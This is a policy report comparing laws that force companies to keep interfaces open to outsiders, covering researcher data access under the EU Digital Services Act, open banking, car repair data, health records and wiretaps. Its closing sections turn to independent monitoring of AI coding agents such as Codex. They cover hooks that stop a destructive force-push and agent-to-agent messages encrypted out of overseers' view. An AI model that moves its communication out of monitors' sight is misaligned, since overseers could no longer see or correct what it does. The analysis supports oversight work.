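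| Apple's network filters, 2020 | Traffic from about 50 Apple programs, for a few months | All traffic, without kernel extensions | Publicity from security researchers |
| Chrome's Manifest V3, 2018–2025 | The ability to block requests with their own code, except in managed browsers | Declared rules, with more features than Google first planned | Complaints from developers and the needs of organisations |

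Apple was the only company to reverse its decision, and it had the least reason not to. People could easily understand why a firewall should cover Apple's own programs, Wardle could demonstrate the danger of exempting them, and Apple could remove the exemption list without bringing back kernel extensions. Microsoft and Google faced complaints about the new designs themselves. They added features and allowed more time, but kept the designs.

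A parity rule, which gives outsiders the same interfaces as the platform's own products, would have helped Mac firewall makers, whose filters received only part of the traffic that Apple's own system handled. It would have done much less for Chrome extension developers, because Google can build filtering into the browser and doesn't need the interface it took away from extensions. The rule protects outsiders only while the platform's own products use the same interfaces.

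## The right to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

When Twitter ended free access to its API in early 2023, researchers had no legal way to object. Later that year, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines, began requiring the largest services to share data with researchers who study certain risks to the EU.

A legal right of access lets an outsider enforce a claim to a company's data through a regulator or a court. It is separate from a working interface, which the outsider can connect to and which provides useful data, documentation and enough capacity for the job. CrowdTangle was a working interface for years before Meta had any duty to share its data, whereas Article 40 has mostly produced a legal right to data that many researchers still can't get.

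The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The Commission can fine such a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if the company ignores a decision against it (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Public and non-public data

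| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anything publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts | Internal data, such as which posts the platform showed to which users |
| Who decides on a request | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform has its main office |
| Who can apply | Researchers with no commercial interest, whether or not they belong to an institution | Researchers at a research organisation, which can include some civil society groups |
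| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Platforms must give researchers public data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers need this right even though the data is already public, because they can't study millions of posts by reading them one at a time.

Non-public data can reveal much more than public data about how a platform works. For example, researchers can ask for records of how a platform moderates posts, or for the results of experiments in which it tried a new feature on some of its users.

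Both kinds of request must serve research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, applicants must also disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Applicants for non-public data must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

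### How a request for non-public data works

In October 2025, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities requested data from TikTok about the 2024 presidential election in Romania. They suspected that hidden influencer marketing and political live streams had unfairly boosted some candidates. They wanted public posts that they couldn't reliably get through TikTok's research API, and internal data such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's enforcement guidelines. Two members of the team describe what happened in *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi).

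The Dutch team applied through the Commission's online portal. Researchers can file with the regulator in their own country or in the platform's. The team chose the Dutch regulator, but TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator could only give an opinion and the Irish one made the decision. A team that wants to compare two platforms has to file two applications.

The rest of the procedure comes mainly from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which supplements the Act with detailed rules.

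| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator in the platform's country | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to an approved request | Platform | 15 days |
| Accept or reject the changes | The same regulator | A separate deadline in the Act |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
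| Finish mediation | Regulator and platform | 40 working days |
| Confirm that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days after it begins |

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". This specifies when access must begin and end, and how the researchers will get the data. The platform might send them files or let them analyse the data on a secure system without copying it.

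The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. Under the Commission's rules, commercial concerns may justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal. OpenAI has no comparable duty to the customers who can no longer read the messages between Codex's agents. If it did, a fear of distillation could justify strict conditions on access but wouldn't be enough reason to withhold the text altogether.

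A platform that disagrees with the regulator's answer can propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any stage. If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would take more than seven months even without a lawsuit or an extension.

The rules also address some of the ways platforms have made data less useful. A platform must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, including records of changes to it. It can't require researchers to delete data or bar them from using standard analysis software unless the regulator's request includes those conditions. Twitter threatened to sue researchers who kept old datasets, and a platform that did this to researchers with approved access would break this rule.

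But approval covers only one project for a fixed period. Researchers must apply again to continue after the end date, add a colleague or use the same data for another study. They also can't share the data with peer reviewers, which makes mistakes harder to find.

### Results of the first requests

The Irish regulator refused the TikTok application in February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed on five of seven grounds:

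- The team had not proved that its members belonged to a research organisation.
- It had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.
- Its security and confidentiality measures were not sufficiently documented.
- It had not justified the data and the period it asked for.
- It had not explained how it would publish results while protecting personal data.

Going by the regulator's published list of conditions, the team passed on disclosing its funding and on studying a systemic risk.

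Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, so inexperience alone does not explain the refusal. The first failure occurred partly because the team had sent proof of employment in a language that was not one of the Irish authority's official languages. A regulator that wanted the project to succeed could presumably have asked for a translation.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, but they were asking a public authority for a legal decision that a company could challenge in court. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible advice, but it favours large universities over small research groups, and few academics have those staff readily available.

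Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mainly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access, but the process was improving and regulators were getting closer to granting it.

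Four months later, regulators still had not approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. This is the latest firm information. Weller also described the catalogues in which platforms must list their available data as superficial. Researchers can ask for data that isn't in a catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists.

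*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), a report from September 2026, seems to contradict this. It says that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to non-public data to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch itself described only making a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant only that it had applied.

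There is no good evidence that anyone had received non-public data through Article 40 by early December 2026, more than a year after applications opened. Regulators may have approved a first request that autumn. They must publish an overview of each approved request on the portal, so any approval should become public soon.

Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure. The Dutch team applied on the day the portal opened, before regulators had published much of their guidance. But Ireland's regulator has to decide on requests to most of the large platforms, and that bottleneck will remain even when researchers get better at applying.

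### The Commission's case against X

Requests for public data have a longer history, and X is the main example of a company resisting them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X's duties began on 28 August 2023. The Commission opened its case in December 2023, sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act.

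The fine covered three breaches, and €40 million of it was for X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The other two breaches were X's misleading blue checkmarks and its poor database of advertisements.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence in detail. For five months after its duties began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%, but redactions hide most of the other acceptance figures, so it isn't clear how typical that was. X mentioned only three employees who reviewed applications, all of them part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, yet expected applicants to answer its questions within two weeks.

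Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had failed to get data from X, and so may not be neutral. But the figures come from the Commission's decision, which drew on interviews with researchers and on X's internal documents.

X also turned researchers away by reading the law narrowly. Suppose an American researcher wanted to compare covert influence campaigns during elections in several countries, some in the EU. X could object that the researcher was outside the EU, that the project studied misuse of X rather than its design, or that it was not exclusively about Europe. The Commission rejected all three objections. Research has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, but the researcher can live elsewhere and collect data from other countries for comparison.

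X steered rejected applicants towards its paid API. The access it gave approved researchers was equivalent to its Pro tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. This weakens X's argument that it had to restrict researchers to protect confidential data. The Commission concluded that X had to provide the access free of charge.

X argued that researchers could have requested free access through a general email address from the beginning, and that the Commission hadn't provided enough guidance. The second argument has some merit, because Article 40 doesn't mention cost and researchers had also been unsure whether platforms could charge. Unclear law is a weaker excuse for leaving applications unanswered. The Commission accepted X's position on one issue, how long X gave researchers access.

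The Commission's most useful finding for researchers may be that a contract can't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, and the Commission called such a ban "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12). Researchers don't have to ask permission first, because waiting for it could cause undue delay. X can still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher may then have to prove their eligibility to get the block removed.

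X has challenged the decision in court and has political support in the United States. In January 2026 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision, which it said it had obtained by subpoena, and called it a "secret censorship decision". This is misleading on data access, because the Commission ordered X to share posts that the public could already see and did not tell it to remove any.

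The pressure also affects researchers personally. The committee published documents that named people in Europe who study disinformation, and the US has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the Act. Even a researcher with a strong legal claim might decide not to risk using it.

A court ruling in X's favour could overturn the Commission's findings on scraping and eligibility along with the fine. The outcome may not be known for a long time. In September 2025, the online retailer Zalando lost a challenge to its designation as a very large platform, and its appeal was still pending when Peers updated a list of cases in October 2026.

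### Suing a platform directly

Researchers can sometimes get access by going to court, without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted X's public data to look for bot networks and foreign interference around Hungary's 2026 election. X refused, and the group sued in Germany. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access through its API until 30 June, with no limit on the amount of data.

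*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the judgment. It was written by people who work for the winning organisation and a legal nonprofit that supported it. The court held that researchers themselves have a right to public data and can enforce it. It also let the group sue where it was based instead of having to sue in Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could count as researchers and that the group was a political activist organisation.

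In 2025, the same group had tried and failed to get data from X about an election in Germany. A Berlin court first ordered X to provide access, then lifted the order because the case was not urgent enough, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. German courts generally expect applicants for emergency orders to act within a month or two. For the Hungarian election, the group gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

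An emergency order suits research tied to a fixed date, such as an election. It would be harder to get for a study of how a platform affects teenagers over several years. Other German courts don't have to follow the Berlin ruling, and the EU's highest court has not decided whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves. Still, this group's lawsuit produced an order for specific data in time for the election, while the Commission fined X almost two years after opening its case.

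### What X has to change

After the fine, X had 90 working days to propose a plan for fixing its data access, according to EU Reporter. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and change its terms so that they no longer forbid these researchers to scrape public data. X has six months to do this and must then submit an independent audit.

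That deadline is in January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether X has complied. Even if X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years from when X's duties began.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

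*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) identifies other gaps. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. Its promise on scraping covers only its contract, so X could still use technical measures to block researchers. An auditor might check that X has an application form and a free tier without checking the quality of the data. X has already replaced one auditor, after receiving a critical report on how it handled systemic risks.

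Their concern about data quality comes from testing the tools of platforms that do give researchers access. Bekavac and Mayer had earlier shown how much Instagram data was missing from Meta's Content Library. TikTok's research API supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sent to an ordinary user's browser. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts in the test became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts.

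TikTok had often removed these posts for breaking its rules, so there are good reasons not to keep them public. But some had already reached millions of people, and researchers who study illegal content or election interference need to know what those people saw. Without such posts, the data could make a platform look safer than it is, even if the platform approved every applicant within a day.

The Act doesn't define "publicly accessible" data, which gives platforms a lot of room to decide what to include. Bekavac and Palmieri want the term to cover everything a platform recommends to users, including the accompanying data it sends to their devices. This seems reasonable for posts that a platform has shown to a wide audience. The accompanying data is a harder case. Most users never see it, but it can reveal whether the platform has labelled a post or limited its spread.

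### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings OpenAI extra duties under the Act. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data under Article 40. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. None of these duties had begun by early December.

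The Commission used the search engine category for ChatGPT because the Act has none for AI services. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's web search each month, more than three times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the new duties cover the search function, but that it is less clear whether ordinary chat is covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting chat as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

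Researchers could use the designation to study, for instance, how ChatGPT chooses its sources or whether its answers mislead voters. Extending the designation to Codex would be much harder, because a coding agent that edits files on a company's laptop has little to do with how the public searches the web, even if it uses a similar model.

Designating Codex itself wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a bank wanted a monitor to stop Codex from force-pushing over its main branch. The bank's interest is commercial, and the loss of some of its code is not a systemic risk to the EU. The maker of the monitor would probably fail the independence test too, because it sells a product. Even if a regulator approved a request for data, approval could take 80 working days, and the monitor has only seconds to stop the command.

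Under Article 40, the Digital Services Act can make a company hand over data it holds or let researchers collect data it has published. The Act doesn't make the company build a hook, a point in its software where an outsider can stop an action. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act therefore doesn't help a deployer that wants to block a coding agent's next command. The EU AI Act regulates AI models more directly.

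## Laws that require a working interface in banking, cars, health care and telephone networks

A mandated interface is one that a law requires a company to build for outsiders and keep working. The law specifies how access must work as well as who may have it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act leaves many practical details to be settled request by request. European banking law, by contrast, is detailed enough to cover what happens when a bank leaves five consecutive requests unanswered for 30 seconds.

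Governments passed these laws to get more competition between banks, cheaper car repairs, medical records that could move between hospitals, and wiretaps for the police. The companies that had to provide the interfaces often had little reason to make them work well.

### How EU banking law defines a working interface

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must let a licensed firm read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. For example, a budgeting app that shows a customer's spending across three banks needs data from each bank every day, but the banks may offer competing services. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds technical rules for banks that build a dedicated interface for licensed firms.

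| Provision | What the bank must do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Parity rule | Make the interface as available and responsive as the bank's own website or app, with equal support | Neglect of the outsiders' interface |
| Performance reporting | Publish figures for both interfaces every quarter | Hidden failures |
| Ban on obstacles | Avoid extra registrations and repeated checks of the customer's consent | Steps that wear customers down |
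| Notice of changes | Release new specifications at least three months ahead, except in emergencies | Updates that break outside software overnight |
| Testing | Offer a test system, with support, six months before launch | An interface that nobody can connect to |
| Fallback access | Let outside firms use the customer website or app when the interface fails | Breakdowns that shut outsiders out |

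The regulation's chapter on *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication* also requires banks to provide their technical documentation for free. PSD2 itself lets outside firms connect without signing a contract with the bank, so the bank has no easy way to charge for basic access.

If a bank fails to answer five consecutive requests within 30 seconds, the app's maker can presume that the interface is down. Until the bank repairs it, the maker can use a fallback and connect through the bank's own customer website or app. The maker has to identify itself, tell the bank it is using the fallback, log the data it takes and use that data only for the service the customer requested.

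Most banks would rather not have outside firms use the fallback, and the European Commission used this as an incentive. A national regulator can exempt a bank from providing it if the dedicated interface meets the parity rule, outside firms were satisfied with the interface's design and testing, they have used it widely for three months, and the bank fixes problems promptly. If the bank then falls short for more than two weeks in a row, the regulator must revoke the exemption, and the bank has at most two months to set up the fallback.

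If a bank has no exemption, the app's maker can get its data within minutes of a failure, without waiting for an investigation. The maker could wait more than two months if the bank is exempt, though the threat of losing the exemption is supposed to keep such failures rare.

Banks mostly resisted by adding steps, each of which gives a customer another chance to give up on the app. Some banks made customers type in their account numbers by hand, according to Tink's *PSD2 APIs*. Tink sells open banking services and had repeatedly asked regulators to clarify the rules, so it had an interest in the outcome.

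The European Banking Authority's *EBA publishes Opinion on obstacles* (2020) clarified which practices broke the law, including when a bank could make customers log in on its own website. Some obstacles remained eight months later, and the authority then told national regulators to act by 30 April 2021. If that failed, it expected them to fine banks or revoke their exemptions, according to the European Banking Authority's *EBA calls on national authorities to take supervisory actions* (2021). By then PSD2 had applied for more than three years, and the ban on obstacles for about a year and a half.

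*PSD3 and PSR Published*, by the law firm Matheson, reports that performance stayed uneven between banks and that countries applied the rules inconsistently. The EU has negotiated a replacement that makes dedicated interfaces compulsory, requires parity in the data itself and lists prohibited obstacles, as PwC Legal's *EU's New Payments Framework* (2026) explains. The final texts came out on 23 April 2026, and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected formal adoption by early summer. The EU has kept the basic approach and made it more detailed, which suggests that lawmakers thought the first version worked but left banks too much discretion.

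### The UK's nine banks

In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered nine of the UK's largest banks to offer open banking through a common standard, so an app's maker could write one connection instead of nine. The banks also had to pay for a separate body, now called Open Banking Limited, to develop the standard and support its use. According to Santander's *Our performance and availability* (2026), the authority wanted to increase competition and innovation in financial services.

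Open banking interfaces were often down at first. Growth Street, a lender that reviewed the public data, found that their availability fell from 95% to 83% from one early quarter to the next (MoneyAge's *Open Banking outages criticised*). At 83%, the average interface would have been down for about two weeks that quarter. HSBC had the worst record.

According to Open Banking Limited, the banks' interfaces were available 99.51% of the time on average in September 2026, which amounts to about three and a half hours of downtime. The interfaces received more than 2.9 billion calls that month, of which 0.48%, or about 14 million, failed.

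The early and recent figures may have been calculated differently, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that difference alone. Banks would probably also have improved somewhat with practice. Publishing the figures also let a small lender name the worst banks without access to their internal records.

A bank whose own app is often down can meet the parity rule with an outside interface that is down just as often, a weakness that these figures can reveal. Open Banking Limited's *Availability and performance* therefore recommends a separate benchmark, based on the best-performing interfaces of the nine banks at the end of 2018.

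Whether a bank's interface performs as well as its own app can also depend on the period measured. According to Danske Bank's *Comparison Data* (2026), its open banking interface was down for 0.88% of July 2026, while its main mobile app had no downtime. The app did worse in August and September. Over the whole quarter, the interface was down 0.39% of the time and the app 0.68%. A regulator who checked only the quarterly totals would miss the interface's worse performance in July, even though the rule requires parity "at all times".

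The nine banks have kept their interfaces open for almost nine years. Traffic is still growing, with 2.81 billion calls in June 2026, up 4.4% from May (Open Banking Limited, 2026). The future of the institution that supports the standard is less certain. A group designing its successor appointed an independent chair only in September 2026 (Open Banking Limited, 2026).

### The American dispute over fees

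In 2010, Congress passed section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires US financial institutions to give consumers certain account data on request but leaves the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau did not finalise a rule until October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*.

The rule banned banks from charging consumers, or the firms they authorised, for access. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, sued immediately, arguing that Congress had never intended to make banks share customers' data with third parties. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the CFPB's new leadership told the court that the agency's own rule was unlawful, according to American Banker's *The CFPB plans to kill the 1033 rule. Open banking lives on*.

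JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, then tried to charge data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks. Fintech companies said the fees could put some of them out of business. JPMorgan said the fees reflected the cost of maintaining its data-sharing tools and security (Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*). Both could be true, since fees that cover a large bank's costs might still be too high for a small app.

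The proposed fees angered several of the president's allies, including one of his sons. In July 2025 the CFPB changed course and asked the judge to pause the case while it wrote a new rule, as Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Tells Judge It Plans to Redo Consumer Data Rights Rule* (2025) reported. The next month the bureau formally reopened the issue in its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025).

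JPMorgan reached deals with the largest aggregator, Plaid, and with similar companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, some other banks reportedly took steps to charge for access too, because a court had suspended the ban on fees.

The first deadline for banks to comply, 1 April 2026, passed while the court was still blocking enforcement. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing on paper but not in practice. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review by early August, and that fees were among the issues the agency was reconsidering.

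*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS) reported that the CFPB had been considering letting banks charge for data access beyond a free allowance. Reddit priced its API in a similar way in 2023. Such a rule could be fair to both banks and fintechs, but the size of the allowance matters a great deal, because a budgeting app that checks balances several times a day would quickly use up a small one. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the fintechs to sue, depending on the fees.

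American budgeting apps still work, but they get bank data mostly under private contracts. Congress gave customers a right to that data sixteen years ago, but no enforceable rule limits how much more a bank can ask for when a contract comes up for renewal.

### Diagnostic ports and the move to wireless data

Since model year 1996, US emissions rules have required new cars to have a standard diagnostic port. A mechanic can plug in a tool from any of several makers and read the codes that the car's computer stores when something goes wrong. The port has lasted thirty years, probably in part because many states use it for emissions inspections, so officials would quickly notice if a carmaker disabled it.

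The emissions rules cover only some of the information a mechanic needs. In 2012 Massachusetts voters approved a right-to-repair law that gave independent shops access to much of the diagnostic and repair information that dealers get. But it largely left out telematics, the wireless systems that send data from a car to its manufacturer. As carmakers came to rely more on these systems, more of the useful data bypassed the diagnostic port, so independent mechanics could lose access to that data even if the port stayed in place.

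Massachusetts voters tried to close this gap in November 2020 with a law covering cars with telematics from model year 2022 onwards. According to Nelson Mullins' *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year*, these cars must have a standardised, open platform that gives mechanical data to owners through a mobile app and to repair shops the owners authorise.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, challenged the law in court within weeks. The state's attorney general at first agreed not to enforce it while the case was pending, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Owners and repair shops denied data could also sue, so carmakers still faced some legal risk.

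Subaru and Kia responded differently, by disabling telematics in some of their new cars. The Massachusetts *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022) argued that this proved carmakers could comply immediately. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Plaintiff's Supplemental Brief Regarding Issues Raised in the Attorney General's Motion* (2022) replied that disabling telematics changed nothing, and called the law's requirements impossible to meet.

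The attorney general was probably right on the narrow legal point, since the law applies only to cars that use telematics. But switching the system off gave mechanics no new data, and drivers lost useful features. A company can avoid any law that requires it to share a feature only if it offers one, by choosing not to offer it. The risk is smaller when the company itself needs the feature.

A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' case in February 2025, more than four years after they filed it, according to Seyfarth. WBUR (2025) reported that the attorney general called the dismissal a significant victory for voters, while the alliance warned of security risks to customers and their vehicles.

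The alliance appealed, arguing that federal vehicle safety law overrides the state's. At a hearing in February 2026, one appeals judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law, and the court urged the two sides to negotiate (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The attorney general rejected a suggested compromise. By 24 August, almost six years after the vote, the court had still not ruled (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*), and the two sides were still arguing over whether carmakers had to provide the platform.

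Independent mechanics also have trouble with the software that carmakers do sell them. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 88% of the mechanics surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the right software or couldn't afford it. About one in five repairs at independent shops needed the manufacturer's software, and the median mechanic estimated that buying, downloading and logging in to it took 1.25 hours per repair. The report comes from repair campaigners, and mechanics with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true figures are much lower, such delays make a legal right to buy the software less useful.

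### Europe's 2026 rule for cars

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since June, is broader. It covers the diagnostic port, any other connection in the car that the manufacturer uses for repairs or gives its dealers, and any remote service for the same purpose. If a carmaker moves repair data from the port to a wireless link, independent mechanics can still get the data through that link. The server behind it must be as available and responsive for them as for the carmaker's own dealers.

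Carmakers gained something too. The previous rules had stopped them from adding security conditions to this access, even as other EU laws required them to protect cars against hackers. They may now check who is connecting, with stricter checks for riskier work:

| Work on the car | Identity checks the carmaker may require |
|---|---|
| Reading fault codes | None |
| Recalibrating a sensor | The diagnostic tool, its maker and the repair business |
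| Reprogramming the car's software | The same, plus the individual mechanic, unless an audited system at the business already identifies its staff |

These checks can't be stricter than those for the carmaker's own dealers and staff. To protect competition, the carmaker normally gets a pseudonym instead of the repair business's name, but it can obtain more details for specific reasons, such as investigating a hacking incident.

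The rule also bars carmakers from charging for access through the car itself, but lets them charge justified and proportionate fees for a remote service. A carmaker must prove to the authority that approves new cars that multi-brand tools can get access. Makers of connecting hardware are entitled to have their products tested for compatibility with the carmaker's software, or to borrow what they need to run the tests themselves. If a diagnostic tool fails the carmaker's security tests, its maker must get the reasons and a list of what to fix.

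A carmaker can suspend a tool if it suspects serious misuse, and can suspend access more widely during a major cyberattack. It must send its reasons and evidence to the authority at the same time. The authority has 10 days to review them and can order the carmaker to restore access if the suspension is clearly unjustified or excessive. When Facebook disabled the Ad Observatory researchers' accounts in 2021, no outside body had to review the decision.

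It is too early to know how well the rule works. Some of the most useful duties start on 23 December 2026, and those involving software updates don't start until June 2028. Carmakers may also dispute which security measures are "necessary and proportionate". But the rule avoids the main weakness of the American port requirement because it covers repair data wherever the carmaker sends it.

### Health records and slow enforcement

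In 2016 the US Congress banned "information blocking" in the 21st Century Cures Act. The ban covers any practice likely to prevent, interfere with or materially discourage the use or exchange of electronic health information, with exceptions for purposes such as privacy and security, according to HHS's *Enforcement Alert*. Developers that want federal certification for their health record systems must also provide a standard API. The ban is meant to cover ways a developer could meet that requirement and still discourage a rival, such as taking months to approve the rival's app.

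The penalties look severe. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation (HHS OIG, *Information Blocking*) and can lose its certification. Government investigators have been able to seek these fines since September 2023.

People submitted nearly 1,600 complaints of information blocking between 2021 and February 2026, almost one a day, according to Birmingham Medical News' *The Wait Is Over*. When the health department announced a crackdown in September 2025, its investigators had not made public any investigation or enforcement action under the 2023 rule, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”*. They had said from the start that they lacked the resources to investigate the many complaints they expected (Arnold & Porter's *HHS-OIG and ASTP Information Blocking Enforcement Alert* (2025)).

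On 11 February 2026, the office that runs the certification programme announced that it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to some developers (Alston & Bird, 2026). Healthcare Dive described the letters as the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since the ban. The letters are an early step, and a developer that fixes the problem may keep its certification.

Nobody knows how many of the complaints were justified, and some companies may have opened their systems because they feared a fine. But a company that began blocking a rival in 2021 could continue for almost five years without any public penalty, long enough for a small competitor to go out of business. The European fallback for banks works better in this respect because an app's maker can use it without waiting for an investigation.

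### Wiretaps and the Salt Typhoon attacks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994, requires US telephone companies to design their networks so that police can intercept calls with legal authorisation. Companies had objected to the cost, and Congress authorised $500 million to help them update older equipment. The requirement has lasted 32 years. Police constantly use the access it gives them, and the government has a strong interest in maintaining it. Mechanics and budgeting apps don't have the same government interest behind their access to cars and bank data.

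Police, who once attached equipment to a phone line, can now request a target's data through secure login portals run by the phone companies, according to Nextgov's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden* (2025). The portals are convenient for investigators, but anyone who breaks into one may find sensitive information about many investigations.

In a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, hackers backed by China gained access to lawful wiretap and data requests made under CALEA, according to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025). A foreign government could use such requests to learn which of its agents the US was watching. The hackers also attacked phone networks more generally, according to eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings*. Officials estimate that the campaign affected at least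 600 organisations in more than 80 countries, but that figure covers far more than wiretap systems.

The attack started a dispute over what CALEA requires. One section of the Act requires companies to ensure that interceptions on their premises take place only with legal authorisation and the involvement of an employee. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted this section as a general duty to secure networks against unlawful access. The FCC's new leadership reversed the decision that November. Its chair, Brendan Carr, called the earlier effort "neither lawful nor effective" and preferred to work with companies on security, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025). The FCC's official reason, given in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), was that the January ruling had misconstrued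 the Act.

Carr may be right about the law, since a section on wiretaps is a weak basis for regulating the security of whole networks. But the reversal left a gap in network security regulation. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against it, argued in a dissent published by the FCC (2025) that nothing in the decision would prevent the next attack.

CALEA describes the access that police need in much more detail than the security around it. The EU's 2026 rule for cars covers both by specifying which checks a carmaker may impose for each kind of access. This makes it harder for carmakers to use security as an excuse to exclude outsiders and for attackers to pose as mechanics.

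## What makes oversight independent, and what AI agreements and laws guarantee

The laws on banking, cars and telephone networks require companies to keep an interface working for outsiders. AI companies also give some outsiders access, mostly under voluntary agreements, and recent AI laws add duties. Many of these arrangements call for "independent" oversight, but an overseer can be independent in some ways and not in others.

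### Five questions about independence

| Question | What a company could do with this power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | Choose a lenient one or replace a critical one | X replaced an auditor that had written a critical report |
| Who pays? | Make the overseer afraid to lose the work | Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it |
| Who can end the access? | Shut out an overseer that finds problems | Facebook disabled the Ad Observatory researchers' accounts |
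| Who can edit the findings? | Remove evidence before publication | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind a METR report |
| Who controls the channel the evidence comes through? | Leave things out before the overseer sees them | OpenAI encrypted the messages between Codex's agents |

The examples show companies using these powers, not necessarily in bad faith.

An overseer can pass four of these tests and fail the fifth. Suppose a bank chooses and pays for a monitor for its Codex sessions and receives its reports unedited, and OpenAI has signed a contract to keep Codex's hooks available for three years. OpenAI then can't dismiss the monitor, cut its income, end its access or change its reports. But the monitor still relies on events that OpenAI's software produces to learn what happened. OpenAI could keep every hook firing as the contract requires and still encrypt more of the text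 in those events, as it has with the messages between Codex's agents.

An overseer usually knows if a company has dismissed it or cut its report, but it may not know that some evidence never arrived.

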